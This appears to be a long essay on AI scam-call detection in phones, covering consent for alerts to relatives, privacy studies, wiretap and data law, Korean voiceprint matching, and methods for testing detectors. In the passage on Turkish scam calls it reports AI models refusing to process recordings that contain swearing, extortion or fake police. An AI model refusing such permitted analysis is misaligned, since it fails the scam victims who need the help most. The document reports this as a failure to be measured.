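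If the user can remove the contact at any moment, a scammer posing as a fraud officer will tell them to do it. But a one-day delay would mean another day of alerts for a person who has just realised that their grandson is stealing from them. The phone could instead block changes only during a call with an unsaved number, as Android already does for some security settings. A determined scammer could get round this by hanging up and ringing back, but the user would have a few minutes alone, when the phone could show them which protection they are about to remove.

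Consent given in advance is hardest to rely on when someone's mind is failing. A woman who chose her son as a contact at 70 may object to the alerts at 80, and it may be unclear whether she has changed her mind or forgotten why she agreed. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* quotes the child of a 72-year-old man asking where bad financial decisions end and a vulnerability that needs legal intervention begins. A phone can't determine this. While she can still decide, it could remind her of the arrangement once a year and ask whether she wants to keep it. Once she can't, the decision belongs to whoever has legal authority to act for her, and a phone company shouldn't give a relative that authority just because their number is in her settings.

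## Privacy: being protected and feeling wiretapped

Google and the South Korean companies analyse calls on the phone itself to protect the user's privacy. Some users understand this and still dislike having their calls analysed, and the person on the other end has usually not agreed to it.

### Thirty people and a prototype

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *I know my data doesn't leave my phone*, asked 30 South Koreans aged 19 to 53 to install a prototype scam detector on their own Android phones. The participants spent 20 minutes on each of three activities: planning a trip to Jeju Island, watching a YouTube video and playing Candy Crush. During each activity they took a ten-minute call that played a random, harmless conversation. For half of them, the app ran two AI models during the calls. One turned speech into text, 15 seconds at a time, and the other judged whether the text resembled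 a scam. The other half had the same app without the models running.

Android doesn't let third-party apps record calls, so the models analysed a stored audio clip instead. The study therefore shows how such an app affects a phone and what people think of it, but not how well it detects scams on live calls.

The models put a heavy load on the phone. On a Galaxy Note 8, a 2017 phone chosen to represent low-end devices, the app used about 41% of the processor's capacity and warmed the phone by nearly 16°C, compared with less than 9°C for Candy Crush. Yet most participants were as satisfied with their phones during the calls as before, whether or not the models were running. The main exception was heat during the game, where satisfaction fell by 0.67 points on a five-point scale with the models and by 0.20 without them. Few people would play a game during a scam call, so this is a minor problem.

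The researchers then interviewed the participants in groups and explained that the app would analyse calls on the phone itself, without sending data to a data centre. Most were willing to use such an app or recommend it. Seventeen would recommend it to people they considered vulnerable, such as elderly parents. Thirteen thought they were too young to be fooled themselves.

Five of the 30 participants (17%) still had privacy concerns. One knew that the app only turned conversations into text on her phone, but said she probably wouldn't use it. Another said that, if he exaggerated a bit, it might feel like being wiretapped. With so few participants, the true share of people with such concerns could plausibly be between 6% and 35%. It could also differ in countries where phone scams get less attention than in South Korea.

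### Misunderstanding, or just dislike?

Park and colleagues suggest that these participants may not have fully understood on-device analysis. That could be true of people who feared a leak, but it is less convincing for the woman who described the app correctly and still didn't want it, or for a participant who accepted that the transcription might do no harm but found it unpleasant anyway. Someone can object to software processing a call with their doctor without believing that anyone else will hear it.

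Users also can't check whether an app keeps its promise. The prototype sent its models' results to Firebase, a Google cloud service, so that the researchers could confirm the models were running. These results came from the stored clip and revealed nothing about anyone's calls, but the participants could not have told the prototype apart from an app that uploaded real transcripts.

Park and colleagues propose reassuring users with a message during the analysis, such as "Your data is securely processed locally on your device", and a display showing that the app deletes the data automatically. They also want governments to certify these apps, audit them regularly and publish a list of those that pass. They tested none of these ideas. The message seems the least promising, because a researcher had just told the five participants the same thing and they were still uneasy. An audit would give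 users a reason to believe the company.

In the spoken-warning study by Sharevski and colleagues, three blind participants rejected call analysis. One disliked anyone listening even for milliseconds, and another feared the data would end up on the dark web. Others would accept it only if the data stayed on their device, and one wanted a guarantee that it would be deleted within 15 or 30 days. Google promises to keep no audio or transcript, so explaining this clearly might persuade some people like them.

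### Five questions about one phone call

A company can protect the audio of a call well and still tell other people about the call. The table therefore lists five questions separately. The answers come from the companies' own descriptions and from press reports.

| Question | Google's Scam Detection | South Korean services |
|---|---|---|
| Does audio leave the phone? | No | No |
| Does anything remain after the call? | No audio or transcript | SK Telecom's app can leave a scam label on the number |
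| Does the caller know? | The phone beeps at the start and every few minutes | The companies mention no signal to the caller |
| Could the company widen the function later? | Yes, with a software update | Yes, and they have already added voice checks |
| Who learns of an alert? | The user | The user, and in some services relatives or a bank |

The companies agree most closely on the first question. Like Google, LG Uplus keeps call audio on the user's device, according to GSMA. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug found a similar promise about voiceprints in Samsung's unreleased software. Users can't check these claims themselves.

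Even an app that stores no audio can leave a visible record of the calls it flags. SK Telecom's scam label appears in the app's list of recent calls and on its search screen, according to Asia Business Daily's *A.Dot Adds AI Voice Phishing Detection Feature... Immediate Alerts for Suspicious Calls*. A relative who borrows the phone could see the label, which matters little if the caller was a scammer but more if the app mislabelled a debt collector the user has told nobody about.

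A phone can analyse a call on-device and still report its conclusions to the company. KT has published how many calls its app analysed, so it presumably received at least a count from customers' phones. To confirm that some callers had posed as prosecutors or police officers, it also needed some information about what they had said, though it may have got this by asking the customers. Google's promise covers audio and transcripts, but not whether the phone reports that an alert occurred. Companies should publish a list of everything the phone sends them after a call, including counts.

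Developers also have to train the software on people's conversations. According to GSMA, LG Uplus trained its detector on recordings of real scam calls provided by the police and the National Forensic Service, after software had removed personal details. Those recordings would normally include the victims as well as the scammers.

### Is it interception if nobody keeps anything?

Wiretapping laws mainly target outsiders. A user who listens to a caller on their own phone isn't intercepting the call. The legal question is whether the assistant is the user's own tool, like a hearing aid, or an outsider working for the company that made it. If the analysis stays on the phone and the software keeps nothing, the assistant probably counts as the user's tool in most places, because no outsider learns what was said. But no court appears to have ruled on a phone assistant like this.

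Under New York law, an outsider who overhears or records a call commits wiretapping only if neither the caller nor the recipient has consented. A user who turns on call analysis has consented, which is enough. The federal Wiretap Act has a similar rule, except when the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong.

Section 631 of California's Penal Code forbids outsiders to learn the contents of a call in transit without the consent of everyone on the call. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the state's Supreme Court held that one participant's permission did not entitle somebody else to listen on an extension phone. So if the assistant counts as an outsider, the user's consent is not enough. Callers can sue for $5,000 per violation, and although a scammer is unlikely to do so, a real debt collector might.

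In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued over a Google product that used AI to help call-centre staff during calls. A federal judge let the case proceed because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the data for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. On-device software that sends its maker nothing is in a much stronger position. But a lawyer could argue that Google still has that capability because it can change the software with an update, and nobody knows whether a court would agree.

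In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not possess or collect the fingerprint and face data that stayed on users' own phones. The case involved biometric data and people who had chosen to use the feature, so it is less useful as a defense against a claim by a caller who never agreed to anything.

Section 632 of California's code creates a second risk, because it also bars participants from recording a confidential call unless everyone consents. It is also untested whether a transcript held in the phone's memory for a few seconds counts as a "recording."

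Google's beep could help here, because a caller who hears it and keeps talking has arguably agreed, though the argument is weak if the caller doesn't know what the beep means. A spoken notice would be clearer. Using the beep everywhere also makes sense, because a phone often can't determine which state a mobile caller is in. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the state's rule to calls a firm had recorded in Georgia, where one person's consent was enough. A New Yorker who talks to someone in California could face the same problem.

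In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive requires member states to forbid anyone other than a call's users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting it without the consent of the users concerned. This again leaves open whether the software counts as someone other than a user. National laws can also apply. Germany, for example, makes it a crime to record someone's private speech without authority. Google offers Scam Detection there, so it presumably considers that processing audio for a moment is not recording.

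Voice matching is more legally restricted in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to voiceprints that identify people. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use them, and a scammer won't consent. A European carrier might well need a new law before it could copy the Korean services.

South Korea's Protection of Communications Secrets Act lets people record their own calls, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that an outsider who records a call with only one participant's permission breaks the law. A carrier would face legal trouble if a court regarded its scam-detection app as an outsider that records calls, so it has a strong reason to keep the analysis on the phone and store nothing.

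The legal position may change if the phone alerts anyone other than the user. The federal Wiretap Act defines a call's contents to include information about its meaning, so a text to a relative or bank that reads "suspected scam call" arguably reveals some of the contents, even if it quotes nothing from the call. Where only one party must consent, the user can agree to such texts in advance. In California, such a text would weaken the company's argument that nobody but the user learned anything.

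### How South Korea's carriers got to use criminals' voices

박 explains that Korean privacy law classes voiceprints as sensitive information, so the companies would have needed the scammers' consent to use their voiceprints. The government solved this with a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test, under certain conditions, a service that existing rules would block.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, spent ten months reviewing the design with KT and the National Forensic Service, according to 박. The software extracts only certain features from a criminal's recorded voice, and nobody can reconstruct the speech from them. The phone compares the caller's voice with these features without sending the caller's voice anywhere. The commission also required safeguards against leaks and misuse, and protection for the rights of people whose data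 the service uses.

The government later extended the exemption to LG Uplus and SK Telecom. Samsung and the forensic service got theirs in July 2026, from a committee that fast-tracks projects essentially the same as ones already approved. The committee decided in writing, without a meeting (박, 2026, *삼성전자·국과수, 목소리 지문으로 보이스피싱 탐지*). The services had issued 5,782 "dangerous voice" alerts by September 2026, and in November the commission won a presidential award for its work on them.

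This is a much better design than uploading everyone's calls to a police server. But "irreversible" means only that nobody can turn the features back into speech. The features must still identify the person to be useful, so if the list leaked from one of the many phones that use it, someone with the right software might be able to search other recordings for the same people. The phone also has to measure the voice of every caller it checks, most of whom are innocent.

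The exemption covers a sensitive use of data, and fast-tracking Samsung was reasonable only if the first services worked well. The regulator should therefore publish how many of the 5,782 callers were scammers before it lets more companies join.

### When the voice belongs to somebody else

Voice matching can be particularly unfair to a person whose voice resembles a scammer's. That person may set off the alarm repeatedly, on any phone that uses the same list of scammers' voices, whereas errors from misinterpreted words are spread across many different people's calls.

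If the software wrongly matches one person in 100,000, it would wrongly match about 510 people in a country of about 51 million. The average user would almost never get a false alarm. But if one of the 510 works in a bank's call centre, many of the customers she rings could see a warning that she is a criminal, and she might know only that people keep hanging up on her. A scammer's brother could have the same problem, since close relatives often sound alike.

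The wording of the alert could make this worse. In Samsung's unreleased software, Siddiqui and AssembleDebug found a message about a voice related to phishing, "as identified by the National Forensic Service". The Service, a state laboratory, supplied the scammers' voice data and the phone made the match, but the message sounds as if the laboratory had examined the caller. "This voice resembles one from a known scam" would be more accurate and would leave open the possibility that the caller is someone else.

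The public accounts of the exemption give neither a false-match rate nor a way for a caller to appeal. An appeal would be awkward because the caller would have to provide a voice sample to prove that they aren't on the list. Even so, the forensic service could compare the sample with the original recordings, delete it afterwards and tell the companies to block that match. The alert would first need to include a reference number that the user can pass on to the caller, who may otherwise never learn what happened.

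### Could the phone start listening for something else?

When Google announced its test in May 2024, critics worried mainly about what else the technology might later be used for. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, warned that it could be used to look for people seeking abortions. A message to the Privacy Forum mailing list, *More on Google listening to phone calls*, argued that governments and courts could order Google to listen for other subjects and report them, for one person or a whole country. It also warned that call scanning makes it less clear whether strict wiretapping laws or the looser rules on computer data apply.

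In *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (nadim.computer, 2024), the security researcher Nadim Kobeissi responded to three other experts quoted by the news site TechCrunch. The cryptographer Matthew Green warned that call scanning could grow into more invasive surveillance. Lukasz Olejnik welcomed the protection against scams but feared that the scanning could be repurposed for social control. Michael Veale pointed to proposed EU laws that could require phones to scan for illegal activity.

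Kobeissi called Green's argument a slippery slope. He argued that Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to scan photos for child abuse material was dangerous because Apple designed it from the start to report users to the company and the police. Google's feature reports nothing. Spam filters and photo albums have analysed private material on people's own devices for years, and he saw no reason to treat a more sophisticated program differently. He found Olejnik's and Veale's concerns somewhat reasonable but wanted evidence that Google planned the change they worried about.

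Kobeissi is right that reporting makes the biggest difference, because a phone that warns only its owner is a poor tool for spying on the owner. But the critics were worried about a later government, and Google's plans in 2024 are weak evidence of what a later government might do. Once a phone can analyse the meaning of a call, making it look for another subject and send a report would be a fairly small technical change. The main obstacles would be the law, public opinion and the company's willingness to refuse.

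The EU's Chat Control proposal, which was meant to detect child abuse material in private messages, shows that there is real demand for such scanning. In a letter about the proposal, Whittaker urged Germany to oppose scanning on users' devices. Signal's encryption protects a message or call between two phones, but not from software on either phone. Samsung's unreleased scam check might also cover Signal calls, but users would choose which apps to include, which is very different from an order to scan everybody.

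Neither Google nor the Korean companies have announced plans to detect anything but scams. Some Korean services, however, now alert a bank or relatives the user has chosen. These alerts may be useful, but they are the kind of reporting Kobeissi identified as the source of danger, and the companies that send them can no longer rely on his defence that nothing leaves the phone.

A company can make misuse harder without giving up the feature. It could keep call analysis off until the user turns it on, let outside experts inspect each version, and announce in advance any update that makes the phone listen for a new subject or alert a new recipient. It should also have the phone text relatives directly, so that the company never holds a list of who received suspicious calls. A government could still pass a law to change these protections, but it would have to do so openly.

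### Removing names before a transcript leaves the phone

Some detectors run on a company's servers because larger models work better there. Encryption protects the transcript on the way, but the server has to decrypt it to analyse it. In *One Size Fits All?*, Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025) propose a system called MASK that removes personal details on the phone before the transcript is sent. Users would choose how much to remove by setting how much risk they accept. "Hello, is this Wang?" could become "Hello, is this [Name]?", or just a row of numbers recording that the sentence contained one name and one question mark.

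The researchers tested four methods on real Chinese scam calls and ordinary calls, using four large models as detectors. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the four models. Half the calls appear to have been scams, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

| What the detector received | Personal details removed | Scams caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0% | 94–96% | 96–98% |
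| Transcript with labels in place of details | 100% | 92–100% | 94–98% |
| Short summary written on the phone | about 90% | 72–78% | 86–89% |
| Counts of words typical of scams or normal calls | 100% | 32–98% | 49–83% |
| Counts of names, numbers and other details | 100% | 6–16% | 27–53% |

Replacing details with labels reduced accuracy only slightly, because the story of the call was still there. The detector can identify that a "fraud officer" wants the customer's savings moved without having the account number. The counts removed most of the story. With them, one model caught only 32% of scams, while another caught 98% but also flagged nearly every ordinary call.

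The model Qwen caught every scam in the labelled transcripts, but only 89% of its alerts were right, compared with 100% for full transcripts. With equal numbers of scams and ordinary calls, that means it flagged about 12% of the ordinary ones. Gemini's false alarms fell from about 4% of ordinary calls with full transcripts to none with labelled ones. The figures are consistent with a test of only 100 calls, so these changes amount to a handful of calls and could easily be chance. A service that analyses millions of calls would need a much more precise measurement of how labels affect false alarms.

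The 100% removal rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues used pattern matching and name-recognition software both to remove the details and to check whether any remained. A nickname missed during removal would probably also be missed during the check. A transcript can also identify someone without containing a name. For example, "My daughter crashed outside the school where I teach" reveals a good deal to anyone who knows the town.

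MASK also lets only the user decide how much to remove, although the caller is also being transcribed. In California, sending even a labelled transcript to a company's server without the caller's consent would be much riskier than analysing it on the phone itself.

Wang and colleagues considered on-device analysis but found that small models did badly. One caught every scam but flagged about 42% of the ordinary calls, and another flagged 74%. However, these were general models that hadn't been trained for the task. Training greatly reduced false alarms in the ScriptMind study, and customers' phones already run a small model that LG Uplus trained on real scam calls. A company with access to recordings of such calls would do better to improve the small model than to try to make transcripts safe to send.

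## How to test the assistant's behaviour

Google has published no error rates for its call warnings, and KT's figures are hard to interpret, so outsiders need to run their own tests. They could use one of several collections of scam calls that researchers have built, but most of these make the assistant's job look too easy, mainly because the legitimate calls in them sound nothing like scams.

### A hundred calls from YouTube

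In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models on 50 scam calls and 50 harmless ones, all from YouTube. The models are from the Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Qwen families and are now old. Each model judged every call in three forms.

| What the model received | Scams caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
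| Recording | 88–100% | 0 to 3 of 50 |
| Automatic transcript | 96–100% | None |
| Transcript corrected by a Turkish speaker | 96–100% | None |

Correcting the transcripts hardly helped, which is encouraging because a phone has to rely on automatic ones. The recordings caused more trouble because the models refused to process some that contained swearing, extortion or a fake police officer, though they rarely refused the same words as text. An assistant that stops responding when the caller makes threats would fail the people who need it most, so a test should include threatening calls and count every refusal as a missed scam.

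The perfect scores on harmless calls are weak evidence. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of 50. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be high partly because the calls were few and similar. People may also be more likely to upload a scam call when the scam is obvious.

### Datasets that give away the answer

*TeleAntiFraud-28k* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger collection of 28,511 Mandarin recordings, all in synthetic voices. Some dialogues come from real calls, with personal details removed. A language model wrote variations on these, and AI agents playing scammer and victim produced the rest. About 48% of the recordings are scams. The legitimate ones include food orders, ride bookings and customer service calls.

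The usual score for such tests is F1, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 100. On this dataset, averaged over scams and legitimate calls, GPT-4o scored 50, and a model that Ma and colleagues trained on the data scored 85. *SAFE-QAQ* (2026) raised the score to 90, and a faster version scored 89 after processing an average of nine seconds of each call. A related system already analyses more than 70,000 calls a day, but the paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate for those calls.

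Nine seconds seems too short for software to find real evidence of a scam. In the bank call, the "fraud officer" would barely have introduced himself by then. The software may be detecting the type of conversation, or traces of how the researchers made the recordings, rather than anything a scammer has to do.

In *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on English dialogues read by synthetic voices. Given a random scam and a random legitimate call, it rated the scam as more suspicious 95% of the time after ten seconds and 98% after 20. But the averaged scores of models given only the length of each call also ranked the scam higher 86% of the time. Length is not a reliable sign of a real scam, because a scammer can talk for as long as he likes. When Vo and colleagues trained and tested their system on TeleAntiFraud-28k instead, its accuracy fell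 from 97% to 71%.

Scripted synthetic speech also lacks most of the interruptions, background noise and poor connections of real calls, so Wang and colleagues tested their system for removing personal details on real Chinese calls. Recordings of real calls are scarce because few people want strangers to hear their conversations.

A test set with equal numbers of scams and legitimate calls can overstate a detector's precision, the share of flagged calls that are scams. A detector that catches 98% of scams and flags 2% of legitimate calls has 98% precision in such a test, but only about 5% if one call in 1,000 is a scam. Testers should therefore publish the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, since neither depends on the proportion of scams in the test set.

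### Legitimate calls that sound like scams

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the task much harder in *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* by generating scam and legitimate calls that begin the same way. In one pair, a caller from a bank's card-security team tells a freelance designer about a suspicious overseas payment. The designer denies making it and asks whether there is another way to check. The honest caller tells the designer not to give card details by phone and recommends the official helpline or a branch. The scammer discourages a branch visit, asks for a picture of the card and threatens to freeze the account.

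This closely matches the decision a phone faces in the invented bank call. Three simple text classifiers perfectly separated the scams from ordinary service calls, but with the paired calls they scored between 0.65 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

Liu and colleagues then tested large AI models on two sets of calls, one for June and one for July, each with 600 scams and 300 legitimate calls. The models labelled nearly every call as fraud in 11 of the 27 test runs in June and 15 of the 27 in July. The table compares the accuracy of some of the newer models with that of two useless programs.

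| Model and input | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, recordings | 65% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, transcripts | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, transcripts | 67% | 67% |
| GLM-5.2, transcripts | 34% | 67% |
| A program that always answers "fraud" | 67% | 67% |
| A program that always answers "legitimate" | 33% | 33% |

Qwen3.7-Max flagged every legitimate call. GLM-5.2 apparently called almost everything legitimate in June and almost everything fraud in July. The researchers generated both sets of calls in the same way, so the swing may have more to do with the prompt or the test set-up than with the calls. The models also had to choose between two labels without seeing any examples, and stronger models have come out since, so the results are better evidence about the test than about what today's best software could do.

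Some of the calls may be impossible to classify. When ten experts each reviewed 100 items, they agreed with the dataset's labels only 79% of the time on average. They found enough evidence for a decision in 744 of their 1,000 judgements.

A third answer, "uncertain", would help with such calls. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) gave this label to 29% of 2,742 real-world text samples because even experts could not decide without more information, such as the sender's address. The best of nine older models chose correctly among the three labels about 65% of the time. On a phone, "uncertain" should lead to a check of the caller's identity, so a test should give credit for that response instead of forcing a guess.

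### Phone comparisons that Google paid for

Companies also compare whole phones, but mostly by their features. In October 2025, Google promoted two such comparisons. Counterpoint Research found AI-powered protections in ten areas on Android and two on the iPhone. Google calls this study independent, but PhoneArena's *Android vs. iOS* reports that Google funded it. Leviathan Security Group's *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025), which Google commissioned, covered four phones over a month, and Google reports that the Pixel 10 Pro came out best.

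Counting features doesn't show how well they work. A scam warning that never sounds counts the same as one that catches every scam. Neither firm's public summary gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

These two, like Google's February 2025 comparison, covered only free features that are on by default, so they should have excluded Scam Detection for calls. Google nevertheless reports that Leviathan singled out Android's "scam detection" for praise. Leviathan may have meant the version for text messages.

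Leviathan Security Group's *2023 Competitive Security Feature Review* (2023) used a single phone number and moved it to a different phone every 30 days, so that no phone had an easier number than the others. This method is worth copying, though scammers may still have been busier in some months.

Percentages can also be misleading. Omdia's *Mobile Device Security Scorecard* (2026) rates six phones between 25% and 75% for protection against scams and phishing, but a phone rated 75% does not necessarily stop 75% of scams.

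Tests of security apps are a better model. AV-Comparatives' *Mobile Security Review 2026* (2026) tests how well Android apps protect against malware and includes a false-alarm test. An independent laboratory could test phone assistants in the same way, using both scam calls and genuine ones.

### A fake agency calls 644 older people

None of these tests shows what people do when they get a call. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) posed as an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was nearly 86. They used letters, emails and up to two phone calls to warn of unusual activity on a file linked to each person's Social Security and Medicare benefits. A live agent asked them to confirm personal information.

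| Response | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer or call back | 441 | 68.5% |
| Spoke to the agent but were sceptical | 97 | 15.1% |
| Showed no scepticism or gave information | 106 | 16.4% |

Of the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 106 (52%) were in the last group. Only 15 of them had dementia, so a company shouldn't assume that only people with memory problems need help. About 12% of all participants gave personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

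The real danger could be greater, because the agency was fictitious and the agent did not use a scammer's high-pressure tactics. But the last group includes people who gave nothing away but didn't question the caller. A trial of phone alerts should count those people separately from people who hand over money or a code.

The participants already belonged to a long-running study of ageing and had agreed in writing to its yearly assessments. An ethics board approved the fake calls, and Yu and colleagues did not ask for further consent because the experiment depended on deception. They planned to explain the deception afterwards and include a talk about fraud, but the pandemic disrupted this, and the debriefing was still going on when the paper appeared nearly two years after the calls.

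A trial of phone alerts should copy the ethics review and the choice of people whom the researchers already knew, but it should debrief participants sooner. Someone who has given part of their Social Security number to a stranger may worry about it for months, so a researcher should explain the deception before the call ends, or ring back within minutes if the participant has hung up. Participants should also agree in advance to receive fake scam calls at some point in the next six months. This would make some of them more suspicious, as advance notice probably did in the ScriptMind experiment by Kim and colleagues, but waiting several weeks before the first call should reduce the effect.

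### A test in four stages

An assistant should pass the cheap and safe tests before it handles a real victim's call. Each of these four stages would provide evidence that the others can't.

| Stage | What to measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls | Detection rate, errors on difficult legitimate calls, and timing of alerts | How people react |
| Live actors | Detection rate after the scammer has learned about the alerts | How often alerts occur in daily life |
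| Silent running on volunteers' phones | False alarms per 10,000 legitimate calls | Whether alerts change what people do |
| Randomised trial | Shares of people who hang up, pay or override the alert | How often rare errors occur |

The test recordings of legitimate calls should include many from bank fraud teams, debt collectors, distressed relatives and police officers arranging interviews. Testers should report the results for these calls separately. Otherwise, a company could hide a high rate of false alarms on debt collectors' calls by combining them with thousands of food orders.

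Testers also need to decide beforehand which responses are acceptable for each call. If a real daughter asks for money after an accident, the phone may suggest the family code word, but it shouldn't call her a scammer. If a real fraud officer rings, a quiet note about "safe accounts" is harmless, but the phone fails the test if it hangs up.

To measure an alert's timing, testers need recordings marked with the second at which the caller first asks for money, a code or access. Vo and colleagues could not measure their detector's reaction time because the recordings had no such marks. Suppose the fake fraud officer asks for a transfer six minutes into the call, the alert comes eight seconds later, and the customer confirms the payment at nine minutes. The delay is eight seconds, and the warning time before the payment is nearly three minutes. Testers should publish both figures for the typical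 alert and for the slowest tenth, and count any alert after the payment as a miss.

Actors can then call real phones over real networks. Each actor should play both honest callers and scammers, so that the software can't identify a scam from the voice. The actors should include people with different accents, people who stammer and people who speak through a synthetic voice.

Google dismissed the failed 2024 test partly because the caller wasn't a realistic scammer. Fraud investigators and former victims could help write the scripts to avoid that objection. The actors should get several attempts, with a bonus for each one the phone misses. They could move the call to WhatsApp, call back from another number, have their number saved as a contact or tell the victim to expect an alert. If the phone catches 90% of scams on the first attempt and 40% on the fifth, 40% is the better estimate of how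 it will do a few months after launch.

Next, the software should run on volunteers' phones without showing its alerts. The phone needs to store only the time and strength of each hidden alert, and it can ask the user afterwards whether the call was legitimate. Researchers can check doubtful cases with the bank or company that supposedly called. They only need to review flagged calls to count false alarms. Finding missed scams is harder, and researchers would have to rely on later reports from users and their banks.

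It would be wrong to watch in silence while someone loses their savings. The phone's existing protections should stay on, and the new software should show its alert if the evidence is very strong or a payment app opens. It should show any other alerts as soon as the call ends, while the bank may still be able to stop a payment. The false-alarm count remains valid because the phone records every alert, including those it hides.

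Researchers can also run a randomised trial, making fake scam calls to volunteers who are randomly assigned different alerts. One group might get no alert, another a single alert at the first demand, and a third an early note followed by the full alert. The volunteers could use a test account funded by the researchers, so that they make real payments without losing their own money. Calls that imitate a crying daughter would be cruel, so researchers should leave them out or use a calm request that the family has approved.

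Every volunteer should also receive a genuine call that matters to them, for example from a clinic that has agreed to take part. In a trial with only scam calls, an alert that makes people hang up on everyone would look excellent. Researchers should record how many people hang up, pay, or check the caller another way, for both kinds of call. When volunteers override an alert by tapping "Not a scam", researchers should count overrides of correct and false alerts separately, because overriding a false alert is the right response.

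If about half the people without an alert trust the caller, as in the study by Yu and colleagues, the trial could be fairly small. About 270 people per group would have to answer the phone for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 52% to 40%. With three groups and the same response rate as in Chicago, researchers would have to contact about 2,600 people. Comparing two good alerts would take many more people. If 40% of people trust the scammer with one alert and 35% with the other, nearly 1,500 people per group would have to answer.

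### Why 30,000 calls are only a start

A company might want to show that its assistant gives fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 legitimate calls. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of no false alarms in n calls would be 0.9999ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ **29,956**

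So the assistant has to handle about 30,000 legitimate calls without a false alarm. With one false alarm, the company needs about 47,400 calls in total to support the same claim, and with two it needs about 63,000. The company must choose the number of calls and the number of permitted false alarms in advance, because it will pass too easily if it keeps adding calls until the result looks good.

A thousand volunteers who each get five suitable calls a day would provide 30,000 calls in six days. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and they often won't be. One volunteer whose debt collector rings every morning could cause most of the false alarms. Researchers should therefore recruit many people, account for repeated calls in the analysis, and report how many users had at least one false alarm.

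Even a good assistant would often fail this test. If it raises a false alarm in one of every 20,000 calls on average, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of raising none in 30,000 calls. A fairer test would use about 195,000 calls and allow up to 12 false alarms. The same assistant would then pass about 80% of the time, and if it passed, the company could still claim a rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

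There are far fewer test calls for the groups that most need separate results. With 600 calls from people who stammer and no false alarms, researchers can show only that the false-alarm rate for those callers is below about 0.5%, or 50 in 10,000. With 1,000 debt-collection calls and no false alarms, they can show only that the rate is below 0.3%. Companies should publish these limits next to the error counts for each language, accent, age group and disability, so that readers don't mistake "no errors found" for proof that there are none. They also need to count callers and users separately, because an accent affects how the software judges the caller, while deafness or blindness affects whether the user notices the alert.

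The results apply only to the version the researchers tested. Liu and colleagues plan to add a new set of calls each month while keeping the old ones unchanged. A laboratory could use the same method for phones. It could use the old calls to check whether an update has broken something, and the new ones to check whether the assistant can keep up with scammers. The laboratory should keep some recordings secret, or companies will train their software on the test.
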